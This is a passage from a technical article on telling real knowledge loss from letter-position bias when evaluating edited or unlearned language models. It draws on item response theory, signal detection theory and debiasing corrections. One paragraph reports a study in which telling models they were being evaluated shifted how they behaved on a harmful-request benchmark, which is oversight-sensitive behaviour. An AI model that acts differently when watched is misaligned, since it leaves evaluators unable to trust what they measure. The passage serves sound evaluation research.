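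Phi-3-mini's answers to the radiator question look similar. In each of the three orderings where the model wrongly chose "A", the letter for "heat" ranked second. One question proves little, but if the correct letter ranked second in a high proportion of wrong answers across many questions, that would be hard to reconcile with a complete loss of knowledge.

However, a high rate does not necessarily mean that the model fully knows the answers. A model that could only rule out one wrong option among B, C and D would rank the correct letter second half the time, and the formula would give the same result as if it fully knew a quarter of the answers. The unedited model's rate is a useful comparison if that model gives enough wrong "A" answers to compute it.

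A rate near 33% is also ambiguous. We would expect it if the knowledge were lost, but it could also occur if the edit damaged the link between options and letters, scrambling the order of all four letters while leaving the information intact. So the test can provide evidence that knowledge survives, but it cannot establish that knowledge is gone. A rate clearly below 33% would suggest avoidance.

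### Clues in the options

The discussion so far assumes that a model without knowledge scores 25% on a four-option test. Such a model can score higher on real tests, because the options may contain clues. WMDP-Bio is a public test of biology knowledge related to biological weapons, and researchers often use it to judge unlearning. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the test right. A model that knew no biology but followed this rule would have a corrected score of 28%. If an edit then made the model answer "A" to everything, its accuracy would fall to about 25% on a balanced answer key. The 21-point drop would look like lost knowledge, even though the model knew no biology before the edit.

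Models can use such clues without seeing the question. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports 51% accuracy on MMMU Pro, a ten-option test about images, when the model saw neither the image nor the question; chance would be 10%. Some of this success may still depend on knowledge. *BenchMarker* (2026) gives an example with the options Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model could choose the soda can because it is the only drink, or it could infer from the list that the question is about recycling and answer that question. Only the first route bypasses what the test is meant to measure. *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) found that a model's preferences for individual options could not always explain its accuracy without the question, which suggests that models also compare the options with each other.

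O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove the questions that models could guess this way. They gave Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout and OLMo 2 32B only the answer options from WMDP-Bio. The models scored 55%, 51% and 50%, and all three were right on 405 of the 1,273 questions (32%). If their successes had been independent, the figure would have been about 14%, so the models were evidently using many of the same clues or the same knowledge. The researchers dropped these 405 "shortcut" questions and called the other 868 WMDP-Bio Robust.

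They then used the new subset to test models with 6.9 billion parameters that they had trained from scratch. One model was trained on all the text. Two others were trained on text from which filters of different strength had removed documents related to biological threats. The filtered models are a useful reference because, unlike an unlearned model, they had little chance to learn the material in the first place.

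| Model | All questions | 405 shortcut questions | 868 robust questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |

The filtered models score about 40% on the full test, which would imply knowledge of roughly a fifth of the answers after correcting for guessing. Much of that comes from the shortcut questions, of which they answer about half correctly, compared with about a third of the robust questions.

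But filtering lowered accuracy by 17 to 24 points on the shortcut questions and by only about 9 on the robust ones. If the shortcut questions required only superficial clues, removing biology from the training data should have barely changed accuracy on them. They probably mix clues with knowledge, as in the recycling example, and may also be easier. Dropping them lowers the floor but discards some evidence about what a model knows.

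The robust subset doesn't bring the floor all the way down to 25% either, because it still contains questions that one or two of the three models guessed. If we subtract the 405 removed questions from each model's correct answers, we find that Llama 3.3 was right on 34% of the robust subset without seeing the questions, Llama 4 Scout on 29% and OLMo 2 on 27%. The filtered models' 34% to 35% is barely above the highest of these, so it may reflect very little knowledge of the subject. Another model might also use clues that these three missed.

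A filtered model could also score low because the filters removed many multiple-choice examples from its training data, leaving it with less practice in the format. O'Brien and colleagues checked this by training the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on almost 99,000 additional multiple-choice documents, after removing any that their filter flagged. Both models gained about 2 points on the robust questions, and the gap between them stayed at almost 10 points, so lack of practice with the format does not explain the gap.

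Clues also affect the second-choice test. If the correct option is often the longest, a model that lacks the knowledge but favours "A", and then longer answers, will rank the correct letter second in more than a third of its wrong "A" answers. Running the same test with the question text hidden gives a better baseline than 33%, and comparing the rates with and without the question shows how much the question contributes to the ranking.

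## Item response models that separate ability from letter preference

The know-or-guess model assumes that a test-taker has the same chance k of knowing the answer to every question. Item response theory, a family of statistical models from psychological and educational testing, lets this chance depend on both the test-taker and the question. Its standard versions use only whether each answer is right, so a letter preference that overrides right answers lowers the estimated ability. Other versions also use which wrong answer was chosen, and a recent one estimates both a language model's ability and its letter preference.

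### Ability, difficulty and guessing

The simplest version, the Rasch or one-parameter model, has one number for the test-taker and one for the question:

P = σ(θ − b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

P is the probability of a right answer, θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the question's difficulty. P is 50% when ability equals difficulty, 73% when ability is one unit higher than difficulty, and 27% when it is one unit lower.

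The two-parameter model multiplies θ − b by a, the question's discrimination, which sets how steeply P rises with ability. For a test-taker one unit above the difficulty, P is 62% if a is 0.5 and 88% if a is 2. The three-parameter model adds a floor:

P = c + (1 − c) · σ(a(θ − b))

| Symbol | Name | Belongs to | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ | ability | test-taker | raises the chance of a right answer on every question |
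| b | difficulty | question | the ability at which P is halfway between c and 1 |
| a | discrimination | question | how steeply P rises around that point |
| c | guessing parameter | question | P for a test-taker of very low ability |

With four options, c should be near 0.25, but clues in the options can raise it and a distractor that attracts many models can lower it, as Land and Bikel (2026) point out in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*. If we set c to 1/K and read σ(a(θ − b)) as the chance of knowing the answer, we get the know-or-guess formula again, with a different k for each question.

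To fit such a model, researchers give the same questions to many test-takers and find the parameter values that make the observed right and wrong answers most probable. The scale has no natural zero, because adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty leaves the probabilities unchanged. Researchers often set the scale by giving the abilities a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

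Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, define ability as performance within a particular benchmark domain and evaluation protocol. Anything that lowers the score under that protocol can therefore lower θ, even if the model has lost no knowledge.

### Why the guessing parameter does not capture a letter preference

A model that always answers "A" gets every question keyed A right and every question keyed B wrong. A model that always answers "B" does the opposite. The guessing parameter c has one value per question, shared by all test-takers, so no value of c can describe both models.

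Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, found models that behave almost exactly like this. They analysed the right and wrong answers of 1,348 language models to 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. One task has 250 logic puzzles with yes-or-no answers. One model, BgGPT, got all 122 puzzles right where the answer was "Yes" and none of the 128 where it was "No". Another, Hebrew-Gemma, did the reverse. Their overall scores, 49% and 51%, are about what random guessing would produce.

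Since c cannot vary between test-takers, the fit can only represent the effect of a letter preference as a change in θ. The two hypothetical models described earlier both fell from 85% to 55% accuracy, one because it lost half its knowledge and the other because it answered "A" to half of the questions it knew. If every question has a = 1, b = 0 and c = 0.25, an accuracy of 85% corresponds to an ability of 1.39 and an accuracy of 55% to −0.41. Both models therefore appear to have lost 1.8 units of ability, although the second has lost no knowledge.

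An uneven answer key can also hide a lack of ability. If 40% of the correct answers are at A, a model that always answers "A" gets an estimated θ of −1.39, the same as a model that knows a fifth of the answers.

One remedy, used by Luo and colleagues, is to give every model a separate effect for each correct answer. A model can then have, for example, a positive effect on questions whose answer is "Yes" and a negative one on those whose answer is "No". These effects made a large difference to some models' ranks. A version of Phi-3-mini and a DeepSeek model differed by only 14 right answers in total, but leaving the answer effects out of their scores moved the Phi model from rank 396 to 814 and the DeepSeek model from 344 to 97.

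The adjusted scores are not necessarily better measures of knowledge. In a separate test of 17 language models, Luo and colleagues compared rankings based on answer letters with a ranking based on the option texts, without letters. The rank correlation was 0.98 before they added letter effects to the item response model and 0.88 afterwards. An effect for questions whose correct answer is A may reflect the letter, the position or the content of those questions, so removing all of it can remove real differences in ability. The method also uses only whether each answer is right or wrong, so it cannot distinguish two language models that get the same questions right.

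### Estimating the guessing parameter

Even without letter preferences, c is hard to estimate. It describes what happens at very low ability, and for an easy question there may be hardly any test-takers at that level. Other parameter values can then produce almost the same curve over the range where there are data:

| Ability | c = 0.25, a = 1, b = −2 | c = 0, a = 0.97, b = −2.41 |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 33.9% | 17.6% |
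| −1 | 79.8% | 79.7% |
| 0 | 91.1% | 91.2% |
| 1 | 96.4% | 96.5% |
| 2 | 98.7% | 98.6% |

If all the test-takers have abilities between −1 and 2, it would take an enormous sample to tell whether the guessing parameter is 0.25 or 0. The two curves separate only at much lower abilities, where a badly damaged model may end up.

Educational testers can collect many answers per question. *Multimodal Item Parameter Estimation using Simulated Response Probabilities* (Ormerod and Kim, 2026) used about 2,860 student responses per question on average, whereas studies of language models often include 100 to 200 models. Land and Bikel, who used 114 models, fixed c at the chance level while estimating the models' abilities, then let it vary.

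They also used a fourth parameter, an upper limit on P, to look for errors in the answer keys. If strong models increasingly reject the official answer, that answer may be wrong. Of the 200 questions their method ranked as most suspicious, a language model judged 95% to have wrong keys. Such questions are worth removing before comparing a model with its edited version, because moving away from a wrong key is not a loss of knowledge.

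### A separate curve for each option

The models so far treat all wrong answers as the same. Bock (1972), in *Estimating item parameters and latent ability when responses are scored*, instead gave each option two parameters of its own. In this nominal response model, option k has a utility that depends on ability, and options with higher utilities are more probable:

p_k = exp(a_k θ + m_k) / Σ exp(a_r θ + m_r), summed over all options r

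Here m_k is the option's basic attractiveness and a_k determines how its appeal changes with ability. In an example from Penfield (2014), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Polytomous Item Response Theory Models*, the correct option has a = 0 and m = 0. The three distractors have a = −1.5, −2 and −1.5, and m = 0, 0 and −1. The formula then gives these probabilities:

| Ability | Correct option | Distractor 1 | Distractor 2 | Distractor 3 |
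|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1% | 24% | 66% | 9% |
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 30% | 11% |
| 2 | 92% | 5% | 2% | 2% |

Distractor 2 appeals most to the weakest test-takers, so choosing it is evidence of lower ability than choosing distractor 1. Bock applied the model to 20 vocabulary questions. Taking account of which wrong answers people chose made ability estimates substantially more precise for people below the median but hardly changed them for people above it, because weaker test-takers give more wrong answers.

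Distractor 2 attracts test-takers because of its content rather than a letter preference. The most tempting distractor in another question may have a different letter. A test-taker with low ability would therefore spread wrong answers over the letters, unless the test happened to put these distractors at the same letter.

In the nominal model, the chance of a right answer approaches zero at low ability, which leaves no room for lucky guesses. The multiple-choice model that Thissen and Steinberg introduced in 1984 adds a hidden "don't know" state to solve this. Ormerod and Kim write a version of it as

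p_k = ( exp(a_k θ + m_k) + d_k ) / ( 1 + Σ exp(a_r θ + m_r) )

The 1 in the denominator stands for the "don't know" state, and d_k is the share of test-takers in that state who pick option k. The d_k add up to 1. An earlier version by Samejima sets them all to 1/K, so test-takers who don't know the answer are equally likely to pick each option.

With d_A above 1/K, the model can describe a question on which people tend to guess "A". However, d_A is the same for every test-taker, so the model cannot describe one test-taker who guesses "A" and another who guesses "D". *A Two-Dimensional Multiple-Choice Model Accounting for Omissions* (Kreitchmann, Abad and Ponsoda, 2018) includes a trait for how readily each test-taker skips a question when they do not know the answer. Describing letter preference in language models requires a similar parameter for each language model.

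### Adding a language model's own habits

Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, extended Bock's model in this way. Their LLM nominal response model uses the probabilities of all the answer letters, not just the most probable one. For each language model it estimates an ability, plus three kinds of habit. The utility of option k becomes

u_k = s · (a_k θ + m_k + δ_k)

As before, a_k and m_k are parameters of the question. The sharpness s describes how concentrated the model's probabilities are. Doubling s doubles the differences between the utilities and makes the favourite option more probable, without changing the order of the options. Without s, a model that is merely more confident could appear to have a different ability.

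The model adds a positional preference δ_k to whichever option is in place k. Because δ_k is the same on every question, the fit can separate it from the attractiveness of a particular option. Each question appears with its options in only one order and its letters in the usual sequence, so δ_k combines a preference for the letter with a preference for the place.

The other two terms describe what the model does when a question is too hard for it. The fallback gate is a weight between 0 and 1:

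G = σ( w − κ(θ − b) )

Here w and κ are constants that all models and questions share, and b is the question's difficulty. G is close to 0 when ability is far above the difficulty and close to 1 when it is far below. The nominal model has no single difficulty parameter, so Fei and colleagues approximate the ability at which the correct option is as probable as all the wrong ones combined. For Penfield's example, their formula gives 0.50, and the exact value is 0.51.

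The fallback pattern ρ_k is the model's own set of letter scores for such situations. The gate sets how much it counts:

p_k is proportional to exp( (1 − G) · u_k + G · ρ_k )

The utilities determine the answer on an easy question, while the fallback pattern determines it on a very hard one. Both the positional preferences δ and the fallback scores ρ can favour the letter A, but δ has an effect whenever the utilities matter, while ρ matters mostly on hard questions. The positional preferences must sum to zero, and so must the fallback scores, so a model has eight free parameters on a four-option test: ability, sharpness, three positional preferences and three fallback scores.

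Fei and colleagues fitted this to 189 language models and 31,554 questions from 14 benchmarks. The models answered without worked examples or written reasoning. The researchers held back a fifth of the model-question pairs at a time and predicted the missing results:

| Item response model | Right or wrong predicted | Chosen option predicted |
|---|---|---|
| One-parameter | 80.9% | 61.2% |
| Two-parameter | 81.6% | 63.7% |
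| Three-parameter | 82.3% | 64.2% |
| Four-parameter | 82.3% | 64.3% |
| Bock's model, fitted to chosen letters | 81.5% | 67.0% |
| Bock's model, fitted to probabilities | 81.6% | 65.7% |
| LLM nominal response model | 84.0% | 70.7% |

The first four models only predict whether an answer is right, so Fei and colleagues divided the probability of a wrong answer among the wrong options according to how often language models chose them in the training data. The full model beats the best of these four by 1.6 percentage points at predicting whether an answer is right, and by 6.4 points at predicting which option is chosen.

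These gains do not show that the model separates the different habits correctly. Removing the positional preference lowers accuracy in predicting the chosen option by 0.14 points, removing the fallback terms by 0.16, and removing sharpness by 0.28. Removing all of them, which leaves Bock's model fitted to probabilities, lowers it by 5 points. Evidently, when one term is removed, the others can account for much of what it explained. A fit can therefore predict answers well and still attribute a preference for "A" to the wrong term.

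The evidence for the ability estimates is better. Fei and colleagues compared the estimates for 48 of the models with scores from Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot replies. The rank correlation was 0.92, compared with 0.87 for plain accuracy and 0.77 for Bock's model fitted to probabilities. So including the habits seems to make θ a better measure of how capable a model is, although votes on chatbot replies do not test knowledge.

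### How the two kinds of change differ on one question

For example, a model might have utilities of 0 for A, 1 for B, 2.5 for C and 0 for D on a question whose correct answer is C. If the sharpness is 1 and the fallback gate is closed, the model answers "C" with a probability of 72%.

If an edit adds 4 to the positional preference for A, the answer changes to "A", but C still has a higher utility than B and D. If the edit instead lowers the model's ability, so that the utility of C falls to 0.5 while the others stay the same, the answer changes to "B", the most attractive distractor.

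| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 5.9% | 16.1% | 72.1% | 5.9% |
| 4 added to A | 77.4% | 3.9% | 17.3% | 1.4% |
| Utility of C lowered to 0.5 | 15.7% | 42.7% | 25.9% | 15.7% |
| Both changes | 91.0% | 4.5% | 2.7% | 1.7% |

In the second and fourth rows the answer is "A", and the letter readout would show no difference. But C comes second if only the preference changed, while B comes second if the ability fell as well. The second-choice test uses the same information. The item response model also accounts for how attractive each distractor is to models in general, which makes B's second place easier to interpret.

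### How lost ability can lead to a single letter

In this example, lower ability led to choosing a tempting wrong option, which could have had any letter. When the fallback gate is open, lower ability can also lead to choosing the same letter on many questions.

Suppose the model answers the same question with a fallback pattern of 3 for A and −1 for each other letter, and has no positional preference. Let w be 0 and κ be 2, and let each unit of ability add 1 to the utility of C. Before the edit, the model's ability is 0.95 above the question's difficulty, so G is 0.13. The combined scores are 0.39 for A, 0.74 for B, 2.04 for C and −0.13 for D, so the model answers "C".

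If the edit lowers the ability by 2 units, the utility of C falls to 0.5 as before. But the ability is now 1.05 below the difficulty, and G rises to 0.89. The scores become 2.67, −0.78, −0.84 and −0.89, and the model answers "A" with a probability of 92%. Its fallback pattern has not changed. The pattern still decides only the questions that are too hard for the model, but the edit has made many more questions too hard.

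So even a large shift toward "A" fits knowledge loss, since the fallback can produce "A" on nearly every hard question.

A correct second choice does not rule out a partial loss of ability. If the utility of C falls only to 1.5, the model again answers "A" but ranks C second.

Lower sharpness can have a similar effect. If s falls from 1 to 0.2 while ability stays at its original level, C's score drops to 0.30 and A's stays at 0.39. The model answers "A" because its preferences between the options are now too weak to outweigh a small contribution from the fallback pattern.

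Letter probabilities on easy questions that the edited model still gets right can help to tell a fixed preference from a fallback. Suppose C has a utility of 6 and the other options have 0. If a fixed preference adds 4 to A, the model still answers "C", but A is about 55 times as probable as B. If the model has instead lost 2 units of ability and has the fallback pattern above, the gate is almost closed on this question, and A and B are about equally probable.

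### Comparing a model before and after an edit

To use the LLM nominal response model for such a comparison, one could proceed as follows:

1. Estimate the question parameters and the constants w and κ from many unedited models.
2. Hold these values fixed and estimate the original model's ability, sharpness, positional preference and fallback pattern.
3. Do the same for the edited model, using identical prompts.
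4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on random resamples of the questions to see how uncertain the differences are.

If the model's positional preference rises sharply while its ability stays about the same, that is evidence of a selection failure. If its ability falls while the preference stays the same, the result fits knowledge loss.

No published study appears to have done this with an edited language model, but holding the question parameters fixed is standard. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) does so to estimate the ability of a new model, and Fei and colleagues do so for models that they left out of the original fit. In Fei and colleagues' test, estimates based only on wrong answers had a rank correlation of 0.94 with those based on all the information, which is encouraging for edited models that get most questions wrong.

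The closest precedent is *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), which fitted two-parameter item response models to the answers of up to 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. On HarmBench, one of these benchmarks, "ability" means the tendency to refuse harmful requests. The researchers compared models with and without an instruction saying that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. When the instruction applied to every question, it raised the estimated ability by a median of 1.69 units.

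When it applied only to some questions, the ability estimate shifted by just 0.24 to 0.35 units. A person-fit statistic, which measures how improbable a pattern of answers is for a test-taker of the estimated ability, worked better there and flagged 80% to 100% of the runs. The same statistic might flag a model that misses easy questions keyed B but gets hard ones keyed A right, though it would not show why the pattern is unusual. The study also illustrates how far an ability estimate can move when the weights have not changed.

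### Where the comparison could go wrong

The comparison assumes that the questions have the same parameters for the edited model as for the unedited ones, a property called measurement invariance. Unlearning is likely to violate this assumption, because an edit that removes knowledge of virology but not the rest of biology makes some questions much harder and does not affect others. A single θ would average over both groups of questions.

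A question's parameters can shift even when its content stays the same. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, fitted one-, two- and three-parameter item response models to translated versions of two benchmarks, using about 100 language models. For the three-parameter model on Global MMLU, the rank correlation between languages averaged 0.51 for difficulty, 0.36 for guessing and about 0.10 for discrimination.

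Dhar and colleagues used differential item functioning to look for the responsible questions. They put two languages on the same scale by using the most stable questions as anchors, then checked which of the others had become easier or harder. The method needs many test-takers in each group, so it cannot reliably detect a change in a single question from one edited model. One could instead estimate a separate ability for each subject, as Land and Bikel did for parts of their benchmarks, and use subjects unrelated to the edit as anchors.

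The scoring method also has to stay the same. Takayama and Shimizu used results for 22 models from two leaderboards, one recording the probability of the correct option and the other only whether the answer was right. With the question parameters held fixed, the same models tended to get higher ability estimates from the right-or-wrong records. Rescoring the first leaderboard by the most probable option removed much of the gap in accuracy. A language model that gives the correct letter a probability of 60% on every question scores 100% when its most probable letter counts as its answer, but only 60% when scored by average probability. If an edit lowered that probability from 90% to 60%, no answer would change, but an item response model without a sharpness parameter could give a lower ability estimate.

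The question parameters are also estimated with error. In simulations by Takayama and Shimizu, this error shrank in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of test-takers, so halving it takes four times as many models. Asking the same model again does not help, because it adds no new test-taker. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into halves and selected the 25 questions with the highest estimated discrimination in one half. On HarmBench, the estimated discrimination of these questions was only 38% as high in the other half. With statistical priors that discourage extreme values, the figure was 76%.

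An edited model may also behave unlike any model used to fit the questions. Few unedited models answer "A" 98.6% of the time, and the shared constants w and κ may not apply to one that does. The original model's fallback pattern may also be uncertain, because few questions are hard enough for a strong model to reveal it. Adding questions that the original model gets wrong would help show whether the pattern changed.

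When one letter dominates, the probabilities of the others may be unavailable. Some companies' interfaces return only the 20 most probable tokens, and Fei and colleagues treat any missing letter as having zero probability. If B, C and D are all missing, their order is lost, along with most of the evidence about why the model answered "A".

The model has no term for damaged binding either, so such damage can only appear in the fit as lower ability, lower sharpness or greater reliance on the fallback pattern. A stable θ is therefore good evidence that the knowledge survives, but a fall in θ needs checking with a test that does not use letters.

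## Correcting for response style

The LLM nominal response model estimates letter preference together with ability, but fitting it requires answers from many other models. A simpler approach is to estimate how strongly the edited model favours each letter, remove that preference from its answers, and score the test again. Psychologists developed the basic idea for people who fill in tests and questionnaires.

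### Response sets in tests and surveys

Some people tend to agree with any statement in a questionnaire, and some guess where others would leave a blank. The educational psychologist Lee Cronbach described such habits in 1946 and 1950, calling them response sets, and collected evidence that they are stable traits. They are now more often called response styles. They matter more the less a person can answer from the content of a question, according to *Psychology and Methodology of Response Styles*, a report from the Educational Testing Service. A language model's fallback pattern behaves similarly.

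The standard remedy for a habit of agreeing is to word some statements in the opposite direction. Suppose that a person's attitude is t and the habit adds a to every answer, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree):

answer to "I enjoy parties" = t + a

answer to "I avoid parties" = −t + a

Half the difference between the two answers is the attitude, t, and half their sum is the habit, a. Someone who answers 2 and 0 has an attitude of 1 and a habit of 1. In a questionnaire with equal numbers of statements in each direction, the habit cancels out of the total score. Cyclic reordering applies the same idea to letters, since every option appears equally often at the favoured letter.

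Balanced wording does not remove a habit of choosing the ends of the scale, because that habit exaggerates both agreement and disagreement. Researchers can instead add a second trait for each person to the statistical model, one that stretches or shrinks all of that person's answers. Sharpness plays a similar role in Fei and colleagues' model.

Another report from the Educational Testing Service, *Response Sets*, recommends multiple-choice questions as a way to control such habits, but people have habits in answering these too. Attali and Bar-Hillel (2001), in *Guess Where*, found that people answering a single question prefer the middle positions to the outer ones by up to 3 or 4 to 1. The preference is much weaker in whole tests. The journal version, *Guess where* (2003), reports that about 55% of wrong answers to typical four-option tests are in the two middle positions, compared with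 50% if they were spread evenly. Even this small preference makes questions whose correct answer is in the middle easier and worse at separating strong from weak test-takers.

If test writers tend to put the most tempting wrong option in the middle, people who fall for it will choose the middle more often even if they have no preference for that position. *Position of Correct Option and Distractors Impacts Responses to Multiple-Choice Items* describes the effect of position as still debated and reports two experiments that moved both the correct answers and the distractors. Similarly, when an edited model's wrong answers cluster on one letter in a single ordering, the model may favour that letter, or the most tempting wrong options may happen to be there.

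Human habits are also a poor guide to which answer a language model will favour. *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models* notes that people tend to say "yes" to yes-or-no questions whatever the truth. But Bhatt and Ivanova (*RBCorr*, 2026) found a moderate lean towards "No" in the 12 language models they tested.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory separates how well someone can tell two situations apart from how readily they give one of the answers. For example, a person may have to say whether a faint tone is present. The evidence varies randomly from trial to trial but is higher on average when there is a tone. The person says "yes" when the evidence exceeds a threshold.

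The sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the average evidence with and without a tone, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. Let H be the hit rate, the share of trials with a tone on which the person says "yes", and F the false-alarm rate, the share of trials without a tone on which they say "yes". If the evidence is normally distributed with the same spread in both situations, then

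d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ ( z(H) + z(F) )

where z(p) is the point on the standard normal curve that has a proportion p below it. Here are four hypothetical listeners, each tested with equal numbers of trials with and without a tone:

| Listener | d′ | c | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral threshold | 1 | 0 | 69% | 31% | 69% |
| Says "yes" readily | 1 | −0.5 | 84% | 50% | 67% |
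| Almost always says "no" | 1 | 2 | 6.7% | 0.6% | 53% |
| Hears nothing, almost always says "no" | 0 | 2 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 50% |

The third listener hears as well as the first, but an extreme threshold for saying "yes" brings accuracy close to chance. The fourth has similar accuracy and also rarely says "yes", but to a different mix of trials. In 1,000 trials with a tone and 1,000 without, the third says "yes" to about 67 tones and 6 silences, and the fourth to about 23 of each.

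A test with several options needs more than one threshold, or criterion. In *A mathematical model for distinguishing bias from sensitivity effects in multialternative detection*, Sridharan, Steinmetz and colleagues (2013) consider an observer who must report where on a screen a stimulus appears, if anywhere. Each location has its own evidence, sensitivity and criterion. The observer chooses the location where the evidence exceeds the criterion by the most, and gives no response if the evidence doesn't exceed the criterion at any location. The researchers include trials without a stimulus because, otherwise, an observer who can see only location 1 could report location 2 whenever location 1 looks empty, and would appear to see both.

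In these terms, a preference for "A" is a lower criterion for A than for the other letters. The letter readout always returns a letter, so only the differences between the criteria matter. Sridharan and colleagues showed in simulations that ignoring these differences causes systematic errors in estimated sensitivity. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) converted accuracy on four-option questions into d′, which gave 1.91 for the base version of Llama 3 8B at 80.4% accuracy. This standard conversion has no term for letter preference, so it would give too low a d′ for a model that strongly prefers one letter.

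### When the answers misread what the model represents

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, applied signal detection to 44 open models, asking them whether an action was wise, such as using a humidifier in a very dry room. Among the models whose criterion they could estimate well, most said "Yes" too rarely. These models could have a high threshold for recommending action, or they could prefer the word "No".

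To separate the threshold from the preference for "No", the researchers also asked reversed questions such as "Is using the tool a mistake?", where "No" means the action is wise. As with balanced survey statements, one wording measures the threshold plus the preference for "No", and the other measures the threshold minus that preference. In 4 of the 16 models tested this way, the preference for "No" explained nearly all of the reluctance. The other 12 were still reluctant after accounting for this preference.

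Dong and colleagues also used activation steering to change the criterion. On a test of when to call a tool, steering moved Mistral-24B's criterion from 0.39 to −0.13 and raised its tool-call rate from 37% to 55%, with no significant change in sensitivity. An edit can therefore change many answers while the model still distinguishes the cases about as well as before.

In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked six open models, before and after post-training, whether German texts came from a person or an AI. Linear probes on the hidden states separated the two kinds of text well, with a median d′ of 1.35 for short chat messages and 2.66 for newspaper segments. The models' answers mostly had a d′ near or below zero. In 23 of 36 conditions, the model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts.

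Laubrock could still measure sensitivity in these conditions from the log-odds of the two answers, which varied between texts even when the answer did not. The log-odds often varied in the wrong direction. For example, the post-trained Qwen3 8B had a d′ of −1.01 on the newspaper segments, meaning human texts tended to get higher log-odds for "AI" than AI texts did. A preference for one answer cannot cause this, because it shifts the log-odds of all texts equally. Removing the preference from such a model would even out its answers but leave its accuracy below chance.

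Post-training lowered the d′ of the answers by 0.34 on average. Yet probes trained on the base models' hidden states at the text worked almost as well on the post-trained models, so post-training seems to have changed mainly how the models turned the information into an answer. But on another task, judging negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", several base models answered poorly although probes could read the truth almost perfectly, and post-training repaired their answers.

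The authorship result should not be applied directly to lost facts. Simple classifiers based on word frequencies did as well as the probes, so the probes may have picked up information that was visible in the text. The answer to a virology question, by contrast, usually has to come from the model's weights.

### PriDe: estimating a letter prior and dividing it out

Zheng and colleagues proposed a correction called PriDe, short for "debiasing with prior estimation". It assumes that a letter's probability is the product of a prior for the letter and the model's belief in the option that stands there:

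P(letter i) is proportional to prior(i) · belief(option at i)

The method has four steps:

1. Take a small sample of the test, for example 5% of the questions, and ask each one in all K cyclic orderings.
2. For each of these questions, average the log-probability of each letter over the orderings. Exponentiate the averages and rescale them to add up to 1. The result is that question's letter prior.
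3. Average the priors of the sampled questions.
4. On every other question, divide the letter probabilities by the average prior and choose the largest result.

Step 2 works because each option appears under each letter once. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and adding the K orderings gives each letter K times its own log prior plus the log beliefs in all the options. The second part is the same for every letter, so the rescaling removes it. The method needs no answer key. For the sampled questions, Zheng and colleagues average each option's probability over the orderings and choose the highest.

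Suppose that an edited model has a prior of 0.70 for A and 0.10 for each other letter:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed probability | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Prior | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Observed divided by prior | 0.86 | 1.00 | 2.50 | 0.50 |
| Rescaled to add up to 1 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.10 |

Correcting for response style changes the answer from A to C, because the model gives C two and a half times its usual probability, while A's probability, though still the highest, is lower than usual.

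In tests on 20 unedited models, Zheng and colleagues got similar estimates of the prior from 2% and 20% of the questions. The correction mostly changed answers that the models had given with low confidence, and the new answer was usually one of the two most probable in the original distribution. More answers changed from wrong to right than from right to wrong.

The prior combines letter and position preferences, but this does not matter for recovering the answer as long as the test uses the same layout.

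### RBCorr: subtracting the average score

Bhatt and Ivanova's method, RBCorr, does not reorder the options. It takes a sample of about 100 questions with the correct answers spread evenly over the letters, and calculates the mean log-probability m(i) of each letter. It then subtracts these means on all the other questions:

corrected score of letter i = log p(i) − m(i)

Spreading the correct answers evenly across the letters prevents a letter from getting a high mean just because it is correct more often. RBCorr therefore needs an answer key for the sample, but the model has to answer each question only once.

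The benefit depends on how much bias there is to remove. On yes-or-no questions about short stories, the correction raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 59.0% to 87.9%. On four groups of MMLU subjects, it changed the accuracy of the base and instruction-tuned versions by −0.7 to +0.3 points, because their answers were already fairly evenly spread (a total variation distance of 0.02 to 0.15 from an even split).

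Bhatt and Ivanova also tested an older method, contextual calibration, which estimates the model's letter preference from prompts in which a placeholder such as "N/A" replaces the question. It lowered the base model's accuracy on the MMLU groups by 9.5 to 14.0 points and made its answers less evenly spread. A model's preference on an empty question can evidently be quite different from its preference on real ones.

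### Combining an ordering with its reverse

The reversal product uses two prompts for each question, the second with the options in reverse order, so an option at A moves to D and an option at B moves to C. For each option, it multiplies the model's probabilities from the two prompts, then selects the option with the largest product.

Averaging over the original and reversed option orders cancels some letter preferences completely. If the preference adds 3, 1, −1 and −3 to the log scores for A, B, C and D, every option gains as much in one prompt as it loses in the other. But a preference for A alone, such as 3, −1, −1 and −1, only partly cancels. The options that started at A and D still gain 1 each on average, and the two in the middle lose 1 each.

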